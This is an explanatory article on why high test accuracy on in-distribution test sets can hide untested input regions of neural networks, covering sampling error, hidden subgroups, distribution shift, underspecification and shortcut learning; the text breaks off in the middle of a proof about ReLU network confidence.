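# Test accuracy and test coverage: how high scores on in-distribution test sets can hide untested regions of a neural network

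## What test accuracy measures and what coverage measures

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list, such as a digit from 0 to 9 for a picture of a handwritten digit. Most image classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on a collection of labelled examples, the training set, and then run the finished network on a separate collection, the test set. Test accuracy is the share of test examples that the network labels correctly. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how scores on shared test sets became the dominant way to evaluate machine-learning models, to the point that researchers justify a new method largely by beating the best earlier score.

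Coverage comes from software engineering, where testers count the statements or branches that ran during a test and worry about those that didn't. For a neural network, coverage is the share of a defined set of regions, conditions or network behaviours that a test set reaches. Marijan and Gotlieb (2022), in *Software Testing for Machine Learning*, point out that machine-learning researchers test a model to estimate its accuracy, while software testers test a system to learn how it behaves and where its faults are. Because nobody can run a program on every valid input, software testers use coverage to judge whether the inputs they ran were enough.

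### Test accuracy as an estimate

In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of grey-scale images of handwritten digits. The network classified 98.60% of the 10,000 test images correctly and got 140 wrong.

Applying the accuracy figure from those 10,000 images to other images requires an assumption about where images come from. The standard assumption is that every training and test example is an independent draw from a single probability distribution P over pairs of image and label. Data from P are in-distribution, and data from any other distribution, however similar, are out-of-distribution (OOD). *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) observes that nearly every empirical evaluation in machine learning uses test error as a stand-in for error on P. Developers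 often also assume that the data a system receives in use come from P, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls the "closed-world assumption".

The assumption buys a lot. If the network labels a fresh draw from P correctly with probability a, then the number of right answers among n test images follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a loaded coin. The standard error of the measured accuracy is

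√(a(1 − a)/n).

With a = 0.986 and n = 10,000, the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points. Under the normal approximation described in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018), a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so the network's accuracy on P is 98.6%, plus or minus about 0.23 percentage points.

The formula does not include the size or variety of the inputs, so 10,000 random draws estimate average accuracy as precisely for street scenes as for tiny grey digits. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, works out the worst case, a network that is right half the time. The margin is then one percentage point with 10,000 examples, the test set size of many popular benchmarks. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples. Hoeffding's inequality gives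 a more cautious bound that holds for any finite sample without the normal approximation, and it requires about 15,000 examples to get within one percentage point.

The interval depends on two conditions that are easy to break. The test examples must be drawn independently, which ten scans of one patient are not. The network must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. Dive into Deep Learning explains that once developers choose a second network because of how the first one scored, information from the test set has leaked into the design, and the interval no longer holds as stated.

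Recht and colleagues divide the difference between a network's scores on an old test set and a newly collected one into three parts: an adaptivity gap, caused by tuning to the old test set; a distribution gap, caused by the new images following a slightly different distribution; and sampling error. The binomial formula accounts for only the sampling error. Adding more images does not change the size of the distribution gap.

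### How a small region disappears in the score

The input space of a network is the set of all inputs it can accept. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey each, so the input space has 256⁷⁸⁴ members, a number almost 1,900 digits long. Nearly all of them look like static. The distribution P is concentrated on the tiny part that looks like handwriting, and inputs from some regions of that part are rare.

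Suppose digits in faint pencil make up 0.1% of P, and the network gets every one of them wrong. The test set will contain about ten such images, which account for ten of the 140 errors. They lower accuracy by 0.1 points, less than half the margin of error, so no one could detect the flaw from the score alone.

A school installs the system to read pupils' forms, where 20% of the digits are in faint pencil. The network misreads every faint-pencil digit and reads 98.7% of the others correctly (9,860 out of 9,990), so its accuracy at the school is 0.8 × 98.7% + 0.2 × 0%, or about 79%. The network has not changed, and 98.6% is still a good estimate of its accuracy on P.

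Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a set of ten datasets for studying how models cope with changed data, write this situation in general form. They treat the data as a mixture of domains, such as hospitals or cameras, where domain d has its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d:

P = Σ q_d P_d.

Overall accuracy is therefore Σ q_d a_d, where a_d is the accuracy on domain d. The weights q_d differ between the test set and deployment. Many combinations of the individual a_d can produce the same test score. Some of these combinations are harmless under the deployment weights, but others, like the one in the pencil example, are disastrous.

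### Regions that are empty, thin or averaged away

At 0.1% of the distribution, the pencil region was at least present in the test set. Rarer regions may be missing altogether. The probability that none of n independent draws lands in a region of probability p is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

For n = 10,000, the chance that a region of probability p contains no test images is about one in 22,000 when p = 0.001 and about 37% when p = 0.0001. If P contained a hundred separate regions of the smaller size, we should expect about 37 of them to contain no test images, and no analysis of the results would show how the network behaves there.

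A region the test set missed can matter even if the distribution stays the same, because a deployed network processes far more inputs than it was tested on. If the region has p = 0.0001, it will receive about 100 of the first million images in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make this point about chatbots. Developers evaluate them on hundreds to thousands of queries before deployment, after which they process billions a day. If query i produces some unwanted behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ). When all the pᵢ are equal, this is one minus the missed-region formula. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites a similar warning from other researchers that direct evaluation has limited statistical resolution for sufficiently rare behaviours.

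A region can also have some test examples, but too few to judge the network by. If the network had labelled all ten pencil digits correctly, the formula √(a(1 − a)/n) would give a margin of zero, even though ten images can't rule out errors on others in the region. *Bootstrapping Self-Supervised Learning of Binary Classification Using Error Bounds* (2026), a study of a robot that inserts parts, prefers the Wilson interval for small samples. For ten right answers out of ten, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, so the network could still fail on a quarter of that region.

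Medical test sets can also contain few cases from an important subgroup. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a network that detects hip fractures in X-rays. The network detected 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90% of the 38 that a radiologist described as subtle. The difference is statistically significant, but its size is uncertain. With only 38 cases, the Wilson interval for the detection rate on subtle fractures is about 76% to 96%.

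An average score can also hide failures in regions that the test set samples well. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found an example in a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. The AUC was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert as treatment, and 0.77 for untreated patients, for whom the condition is life-threatening. The overall figure mostly reflected patients already under treatment, because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had drains.

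In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups automatically by clustering test images by appearance and the classifier's predictions. In chest X-rays, they found subgroups with accuracy below 60%, while most were around 90%. In photographs of skin lesions, they found a subgroup of 738 images with an accuracy of 5%. Those roughly 700 errors lower accuracy on the full test set of 68,496 images by only about one percentage point.

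Of the 738 lesions, 721 were benign, so nearly all the errors were false alarms. The clustering used the model's predictions as an input, so it was bound to group false alarms together to some extent. The 5% is therefore not a finding about one type of lesion. Still, breaking the results down by age, sex and other recorded attributes did not reveal gaps this large. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) likewise notes that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have.

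Fixing an empty or thinly sampled region requires collecting and labeling new images, but when average accuracy hides failures already in the test set, the work is in finding the right way to divide the existing data.

### What coverage counts

To compute coverage, one divides some space into k regions and counts:

coverage = (regions that contain at least one test example) / k.

Accuracy weights each region by how often the data fall in it, while coverage weights all k regions equally, at 1/k each. If a tester lists ten writing conditions, including faint pencil, and one test digit in a thousand is in faint pencil, that condition counts for a tenth of the coverage and a thousandth of the accuracy. Removing those digits from the test set would lower coverage by ten percentage points and barely change accuracy.

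But coverage doesn't measure whether the network's answers were right. In the running example, the test set contains about ten pencil digits, so that condition counts as reached even though the network fails on all of them. A test set can therefore have full coverage even when the network is useless in one of the ten conditions. To catch this, a tester needs both coverage and accuracy, with accuracy measured separately for each region. Hodge and colleagues make a related distinction when they ask that data for safety-critical systems be both complete, meaning it covers the intended operating conditions, and balanced, meaning the proportions within and between classes suit the purpose.

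Coverage depends on how the regions are defined. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes coverage criteria that apply to a model's inputs, internal states or outputs. A coverage criterion is a rule for what a test set must reach and how to count it. Many of the criteria for internal states use the latent space, which is the space of internal vectors that a network computes from its inputs. For a classifier, Vekariya and colleagues use the vector from the last layer before the output probabilities, which has ten numbers for MNIST. Other methods train a separate generative model, a network that learns to produce new inputs, and divide up its latent space instead. Covering one of these latent spaces does not necessarily mean covering the other.

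Two classifiers can arrange the same images differently in their latent spaces. In *Coverage Testing of Deep Learning Models using Dataset Characterization*, Mani et al. (2019) plotted the same test images of 3s and 9s in the latent spaces of two networks. In the first, the images spread from the centre of each class to the boundary between them. In the second, they clustered near the centres, leaving the area around the boundary untested. Mani et al. argued that this made the first network's accuracy more trustworthy. This was a hypothesis, and the second plot could also mean that the second network separates 3s from 9s better.

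The MNIST network shows how far the two measures can diverge. Vekariya and colleagues scored each test image by comparing latent vectors. They found the nearest training image in the class the network chose, then divided the test image's distance to it by the distance from that training image to the nearest one in any other class. They split the range of scores into 1,000 equal buckets and counted those containing at least one image. The test set that gave 98.60% accuracy filled 43% of the buckets. That percentage is meaningful only for this choice of buckets. Merging them into 100 wider ones would never lower it and would often raise it. Whether a region counts as untested therefore depends on how the regions are drawn, and whether a particular way of drawing them helps to find faults is an empirical question.

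### Kinds of distribution shift

A gap in coverage does the most damage when deployment data fall into it more often than test data did. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it receives in use. Hodge and colleagues define the main kinds of shift by which part of the distribution changes, writing x for the input and y for the label.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. One example is a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Worn sensors or heavier rain than the designers expected can also cause it. The pencil example is covariate shift too, because writing a 7 in faint pencil changes the image but not the correct label.

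In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but p(y|x) changes. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* notes that the definitions of some labels can change, for instance when doctors revise the criteria for a diagnosis. Coverage of the input space doesn't protect against this, because a test set can reach every region and still have outdated labels.

The proportions of subgroups can also change. When the subgroups are the classes themselves, this is called label shift, in which p(y) changes while p(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. During an epidemic, for example, more patients have the disease, but it causes the same symptoms. For subgroups in general, Koh and colleagues use "subpopulation shift" for cases where every domain in the new data was also in the training data and only the proportions differ. They use "domain generalization" for cases where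 the new domains were absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no images. They add that the distinction is not always clear, since a domain may appear in training at a very low frequency.

The kinds of shift overlap, so a rise in pencil digits from 0.1% to 20% is both a covariate shift and a subpopulation shift. But some failures involve no shift. Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector for European cars to distinguish causes of failure. A Chinese sign is outside the conditions the system was built for. A rare European sign is within those conditions but hardly appears in the training images. The detector may also fail to learn another sign because the developers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score.

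## How a test set leaves regions empty

Even with more photographs of the rare European signs, the traffic-sign detector's test set would leave out most of the situations in which a car encounters a sign, because each condition that affects a photograph multiplies the number of possible situations.

Suppose ten factors matter, such as the light, the weather, the distance and the dirt on the sign, and each has five levels. The number of combinations is

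5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

A test set of 10,000 images can cover at most 10,000 of the roughly 10 million possible combinations, or about 0.1%. Even if all combinations were equally common, developers would need about 163 million random images, on average, to get at least one of each.

The gaps are worse in practice because some conditions are much more common than others. Suppose each factor is at its usual level 60% of the time and at each of four unusual levels 10% of the time, independently of the other factors. Then about 60 of the 10,000 images will show the one combination where every factor is at its usual level. About a million combinations (4¹⁰) have every factor at an unusual level, and we should expect about one image from all of them combined.

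A network may still work correctly on a combination that the test set leaves empty. If it reads signs correctly in fog, and also at a steep angle, it may well read them correctly at a steep angle in fog. Testers who rely on this can cover only the pairs of levels, of which there are just 1,125 here, but they may then miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

### One collection, split in two

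Mani and colleagues note that the test sets of most popular datasets are handpicked or randomly drawn from the whole dataset, not collected separately. A random split gives the training and test sets roughly the same proportions of each kind of input, and therefore the same omissions.

The digit reader had 48,000 training images and 10,000 test images. If 0.1% of each set is written in faint pencil, the network is trained on about 48 pencil digits and tested on about ten, so the kinds of input that are rare in training are also rarely tested. If the collectors never met anyone who writes a 7 with a crossbar, neither set contains a crossed 7. A network that reads crossed 7s correctly will then get the same score as one that calls them all 4s, provided they agree on everything else. Repeating the split at random doesn't help, because the whole collection lacks crossed 7s.

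*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists many ways such omissions arise. Collectors take the top results of an image search because those are easy to get. They may include more sunny scenes than dark ones. People pose when they know someone is photographing them, and volunteers who contribute pictures may differ from everyone else in where they live and how much they earn.

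Statisticians can often correct for a group that is too small in a sample. If the group has N_h members in the population and n_h in the sample, they count each sampled member N_h/n_h times. This correction is impossible when n_h is zero. Image sets gathered from the web have this problem because a picture that nobody put online had no chance of being collected. Goldman and Tsotsos also argue that image sets can never be large enough, but shared omissions are a problem even if that stronger claim is wrong.

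### The surface near which natural images lie

Any test set covers a negligible fraction of the 256⁷⁸⁴ possible MNIST images. Most researchers don't worry about this, because of the manifold hypothesis, the idea that natural data lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. For example, two numbers are enough to locate a point on a sheet of paper hanging in a three-dimensional room.

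dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, shows how this works for images. Each 64 × 64-pixel image is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. But for a given shape, the shape's size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position determine every pixel. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, therefore treat the images of each shape as a four-dimensional surface. Moving the shape slightly left moves the image along this surface, while changing pixels at random takes it off the surface and towards static.

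Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) point out in *Input Distribution Coverage* that the surface's share of the input space approaches zero as the pixel dimensions increasingly outnumber the surface's dimensions. The network is not meant to handle inputs off the surface, so counting them would inflate a coverage score. A tester can ignore them unless a broken camera or an attacker might produce them.

Nobody knows the underlying factors for photographs, so researchers estimate how many dimensions the surface has. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) did this in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, using the distances between each image and its nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of neighbours within a small distance r grows like rᵈ, so the distances give an estimate of d. The estimates were 7 to 13 for MNIST and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs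 in 1,000 classes, although each ImageNet image has 150,528 pixel values. As a check, they ran the method on pictures from an image generator with only ten free inputs and got estimates of around ten.

These numbers are uncertain. When *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applied eight methods to MNIST's images of the digit 1, the estimates ranged from about 8 to 85. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and says that Pope and colleagues' method gives values far too low.

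The estimated dimension also depends on how varied the collection is. *3L-D* (2026) found a lower dimension for video frames than others had reported for standard image sets, which makes sense because video frames are strongly correlated over time. A low estimate can therefore be a sign of a narrow collection.

The data may also lie on more than one surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found different dimensions for different classes, which fits separate surfaces better than a single one. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026), which builds on the hypothesis, still calls the low dimension an "empirical and conjectural premise". But all the MNIST estimates are well below 784, which is enough to support the argument for ignoring most of the input space.

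### Why the surface is still thinly sampled

Even 26 dimensions, far fewer than 150,528, are hard to cover with test images. Covering every combination of just two positions along each dimension would take 2²⁶, or about 67 million, images. ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as a test set, has 50,000.

Koulakis and Seibold give the spacing between neighbouring points on an evenly filled surface as roughly

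n^(−1/d),

where n is the number of points and the full range in each direction is 1. For n = 50,000 and d = 26 this is about 0.66, so neighbouring test images would be two-thirds of the full range apart. Halving that distance would take 67 million times as many images. If the higher estimates of d are right, the sampling is thinner still.

To see how gaps shrink as data grow, Koulakis and Seibold also fitted surfaces to training sets of different sizes and measured the largest distance from a sample of true images to the fitted surface. With a simple local fitting method, this distance shrank at close to the rate given by the spacing formula, which is slower in higher dimensions. They could check this only in up to four dimensions because their method needs a dense grid of images.

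A network can fill in much of the surface from thinly scattered examples. Pope and colleagues point out that a few hundred or a few thousand images per class are often enough. In their experiment, networks learning to tell two dog breeds apart in generated pictures needed more training images when the pictures had more free dimensions, while enlarging the pictures made almost no difference. A random test set measures how well a network fills the gaps between examples on average, but leaves most of the individual gaps unchecked.

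### Where a latent vector can fall

The classifier turns each image into a latent vector, whose position affects how much to trust the label. Vekariya and colleagues distinguish three positions.

A vector can lie near the vectors of the training images and far from any decision boundary (where the predicted label changes). The vector of a plainly written 7 would normally be in this area. The network detects the 7's features and usually labels it correctly. Most of a random test set should fall in the same area, since it comes from the same source as the training data.

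A vector can also lie close to a decision boundary. For example, a 7 might have such a short top stroke that it looks like a 1. A little noise can then push its vector across the boundary, so even if the network labels this image correctly, it may mislabel a similar one.

An input's latent vector can lie in a sparse region, far from the training vectors. A crossed 7 might end up there if the training set had none. The network can't match its features to anything it learned but still has to choose one of its ten labels, so a correct answer may be luck. Vekariya and colleagues use "untested regions" to mean the parts of the latent space outside the training distribution that the current test set doesn't reach. Their measure of test-set quality, LSCD, is based on this view of the latent space.

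The picture describes how a well-trained network should behave. It assumes that images with nearby vectors are alike in the ways that matter for the task. Whether they are depends on what information about the images the network learned to keep.

### Classifiers and generative models keep different things

Dola and colleagues give the example of a car's front camera. Developers could use the same pictures to train one network to predict collisions, another to steer and a third to spot pedestrians by the road. The three would learn different internal representations, because different features matter for each task. A classifier's latent space therefore reflects the distinctions its labels require.

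A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model that learns without labels. Its encoder compresses an image into a few numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the numbers have to record what the image looks like. Training also pushes each number towards a standard normal distribution, which gives the latent space a known shape that testers can divide into regions. When Dola and colleagues trained a VAE with six latent numbers on dSprites, five seemed to capture horizontal position, vertical position, size, rotation and shape, while the sixth carried no information.

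This makes a VAE's latent space more useful than the classifier's for identifying which kinds of input a test set contains, although the classifier's better shows how the network under test sorts them. Neither gives a complete picture. A VAE only approximates its training data, and if those data had no crossed 7s, it had no examples from which to learn about crossbars.

### Different inputs with the same vector

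The digit classifier reduces 784 pixel values to ten numbers, so it has to discard a lot. Much of this is desirable, as a 7 shifted by one pixel is still a 7. The trouble starts when the network discards differences that matter. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, describe "feature collapse", in which distinct inputs get identical vectors. Writing h(x) for the vector of input x, and d for a distance that reflects meaningful differences between inputs, they want

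L₁ d(x₁, x₂) ≤ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≤ L₂ d(x₁, x₂)

for some positive constants L₁ and L₂. The right-hand inequality keeps similar inputs close together. The left-hand one keeps different inputs apart, and it fails under feature collapse.

One example is a network trained only on cats and dogs. When the input is a mouse, the early layers still separate it from a cat, but that difference has collapsed by the last layer before the output, so the network labels the mouse a cat. Its training never required it to keep the features that distinguish mice.

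In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) saw something similar in networks trained on handwritten digits. In two standard designs, images of clothing fell in parts of the latent space as densely filled as the parts where digits fell. A third design, with a constraint on its layers meant to preserve distances, separated clothing from digits better. One of the two standard designs was LeNet, the family that Vekariya and colleagues' MNIST network belongs to.

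In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an ImageNet classifier that can run backwards, from its full output to the input. Only 1,000 of its output numbers, the class scores, decide the label. The researchers combined one image's class scores with another image's remaining numbers and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second image but had exactly the same class scores as the first. The classifier was about as accurate as common ones of the time, and an ordinary network had the same weakness, though the scores matched only approximately.

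Information can even be lost before an image reaches the network. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) made pairs of images that call for opposite answers but become identical once the system shrinks them to its working size. The model then cannot tell them apart, however much it reasons.

Researchers constructed all these matches on purpose, so they don't show how often natural images match. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) instead searched existing image collections for pairs that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, represents almost identically but a network trained only on images represents very differently. It found such pairs, and they differ visibly, but selecting them by this disagreement reveals little about how common they are. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that further training helps CLIP tell more of them apart.

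There is also evidence that classifiers keep more information about their inputs than these cases suggest. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) trained a second network to rebuild images from a classifier's class scores alone, and got high-quality reconstructions. Both results can be true, because the scores may be enough to pick out a likely natural image even if many unnatural images share them.

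A test image in some part of the classifier's latent space therefore doesn't show that the test covered every kind of input that lands there. A cat image can land where a mouse image would, so that region can look covered even if the test included no mice. Test accuracy won't expose the problem either. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives a toy example of networks that perform equally well on the test even though one of them suffers from feature collapse.

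### When a random test set is the right one

A random test set is still valid for estimating average accuracy. In the road-sign example, if all 9,765,625 combinations are equally common, both in the test and in use, about 99.9% of the signs that cars encounter will show a combination missing from the test set. The accuracy estimate is still as precise as the binomial formula implies, because the tested combinations are a random sample of all of them.

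Spreading the test evenly over conditions would give a worse estimate of accuracy on the original distribution. If faint pencil were one of ten writing conditions with equal shares of the digit test, and the network read 98.7% of the digits in the other nine, it would score about 89%, even though its accuracy on the original distribution is 98.6%. A random sample may also include conditions that nobody thought to list.

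The case for random testing is strong when the test data match the data in deployment. Goldman and Tsotsos give the hypothetical example of a hospital that tests a model on every X-ray it took in a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, the collection works as a random sample of the X-rays the model will process there. Applying the result to neighbouring hospitals also requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution. The test score can't confirm either assumption, and Goldman and Tsotsos consider such random samples the exception among image datasets.

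Even when the test distribution perfectly matches the population, average accuracy can hide a small group that the network always gets wrong, as it did with faint pencil. If such a group makes up 0.01% of the population, a random test set of 10,000 images will include about one example from it. Getting 100 examples at random would take about a million images, but developers who know the group exists can collect 100 directly and report the network's accuracy on them separately.

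## What a network does where it was not tested

A classifier gives a label to every input it can accept, including a crossed 7, a picture of a mouse or pure static. It has no way to withhold a label unless its developers add one. Testing checks only the labels on the test images. On other inputs, the labels depend on which function training happened to produce, and many different functions agree on all the images that anyone checked.

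### Equal scores, different networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this problem its usual name, underspecification, in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different networks that score about equally well on in-distribution test data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, if the only equation is x + y = 10, then 3 and 7 is as good an answer as 4 and 6.

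Researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on the ordinary validation images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points between copies. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Sampling error can't explain that spread, because the binomial standard error for 50,000 images is only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on the ordinary images also did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the pixelated ones.

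Copies with equal accuracy can also make different mistakes. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the validation images. They disagreed on 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images of the same classes. The increase is partly due to low accuracy on ObjectNet, since two networks that are both wrong often choose different wrong labels.

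In an underspecified problem, a network with the right rule would score just as well as one with a wrong rule, but nothing in the procedure selects it. A different problem arises when the training set rewards the wrong rule. D'Amour and colleagues give the example of skin-lesion photographs in which doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks can carry information that the rest of the image lacks, so a network has to use them to get the best possible test score. Every copy of the network would then tend to have the same fault, so comparing copies would not reveal it.

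Later work has found the same pattern in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech model six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. Every run started from the same weights, so the random seed affected little more than the order of the data. The runs' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by as much as 8.57 points on Common Voice, a separate collection of recordings. The run with the best audiobook score had the highest error rate on Common Voice.

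This makes it risky to compare two designs by training one network of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show how variation between seeds increases the amount of evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model beats another.

Networks can differ systematically on untested inputs. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data perfectly. One accepts a string if it has as many opening as closing brackets, while the other also requires the brackets to nest properly. The training data included no strings like "())(", which pass the first rule but fail the second. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on in-distribution data. On the missing strings, most networks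 fell into two clusters, one for each rule. A few followed a third rule that looked only at the first bracket. They could not have been using this rule on the in-distribution data, because it gets half of the invalid strings there wrong.

Li and colleagues could often tell which rule a network would follow by examining only its internal activity on in-distribution strings. This is encouraging, but they knew the candidate rules in advance, and nobody has a complete list of the rules a network might learn from photographs.

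### Shape, colour and shortcuts

Suppose every circle in a collection of pictures is red and every square is blue. Classifier S uses only shape, and classifier C uses only colour. Both score 100% on any test set from this collection, however large.

Now suppose that a fraction r of the objects in use have the other colour. S still gets 100%, while C's accuracy is

1 − r.

C is therefore right 90% of the time if one object in ten has switched colour, and never right if they all have. The test set contained only two of the four combinations of shape and colour. The classifiers differ only on the other two, blue circles and red squares.

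C is what Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, call a shortcut, a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more demanding conditions. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with that hospital's pneumonia rate. It did much worse on scans from new hospitals.

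Scimeca, Oh and colleagues ran a version of the shape and colour test on real networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021). They added colours to dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes, and made a training set with three classes in which colour, shape, size and orientation each identified the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these features.

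All three network designs scored close to 100% when the researchers counted colour as the right answer. When they counted one of the other features, two designs scored 33.3%. A network that uses only colour would get this score, because with three classes the colour agrees with the other feature a third of the time. The third design also made some use of the other features. The reliance on colour held across ten runs with different starting weights. Scimeca and colleagues attribute it to simplicity, since colour takes less information to describe than shape, and far more settings of a network's weights implement simple rules than complex ones.

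Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks trained on ImageNet tended to group objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of this preference varied greatly between random seeds, even though the networks were almost equally accurate. The feature a network relies on can therefore depend on the data, the task and sometimes the seed.

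### Birds on the wrong background

The standard test for shortcuts in image classifiers is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird appear on the matching background, so a network can use this spurious correlation as a shortcut.

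Their network had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in its worst group. Stopping training early lowered average accuracy to 93.8% and accuracy in the worst group to 6.7%. Two networks with similar average accuracy can therefore differ widely on the rare combinations.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the accuracy for all four groups and tries to improve the worst without knowing which group each image belongs to. Kumar's idea is that a network classifies most birds by a shared rule, such as the background, but has to memorise the exceptions one by one, so its labels for them change easily. Kumar blurred each training image and flagged it if the trained network's label changed. This flagged about 70% of the birds on the wrong background, but 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water. Kumar then retrained the network, showing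 it flagged and unflagged images equally often within each class.

| Group | Training images | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, rebalanced on flagged images | Accuracy, rebalanced on true groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

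The network with standard training gets about 97% when the groups are weighted by their share of the training set, so a random test set would have shown almost nothing wrong. Rebalancing on the flagged images raised accuracy in the worst group from 57.3% to 80.8%, most of the way to the 85.8% that Kumar got using the true groups, even though 293 of the 462 flagged images were ordinary birds on matching backgrounds. This is an early sign that the method works, but one dataset and one seed are too few to tell how well it works in general.

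The 240 birds on the wrong background are a small part of the training set, but removing them greatly reduces accuracy in the worst group. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained networks with and without these birds. Accuracy in the worst group was 74.9% with them and 33.4% without them. The second figure is worse than random guessing, as we would expect from a network that often relies on the background. An established remedy, retraining the last layer on data balanced between groups, reached 90.7% with these birds and 15.1% without them.

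Remedies that train a network for the worst case over known groups give no direct control over its performance on other groups, including those nobody has identified, as Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*. They prove that a network trained this way can perform worse on an omitted group than one trained in the standard way, though this need not happen to every omitted group.

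### Why confidence gives no protection

One might hope that a network would at least be unsure of its answers on unfamiliar inputs. A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1. Its confidence is the largest of these. With two logits a and b, where a is the larger, the confidence is

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

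A two-class network's confidence depends only on the difference between its two logits, so it doesn't measure how close the input is to any training example.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network, can assign high confidence to predictions on inputs unlike any they were trained on. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive, and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. The input space therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own function of this kind.

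Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves away from the origin in a straight line. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one and stay there. From then on, the logit of class k is

α(vₖ · x) + cₖ,

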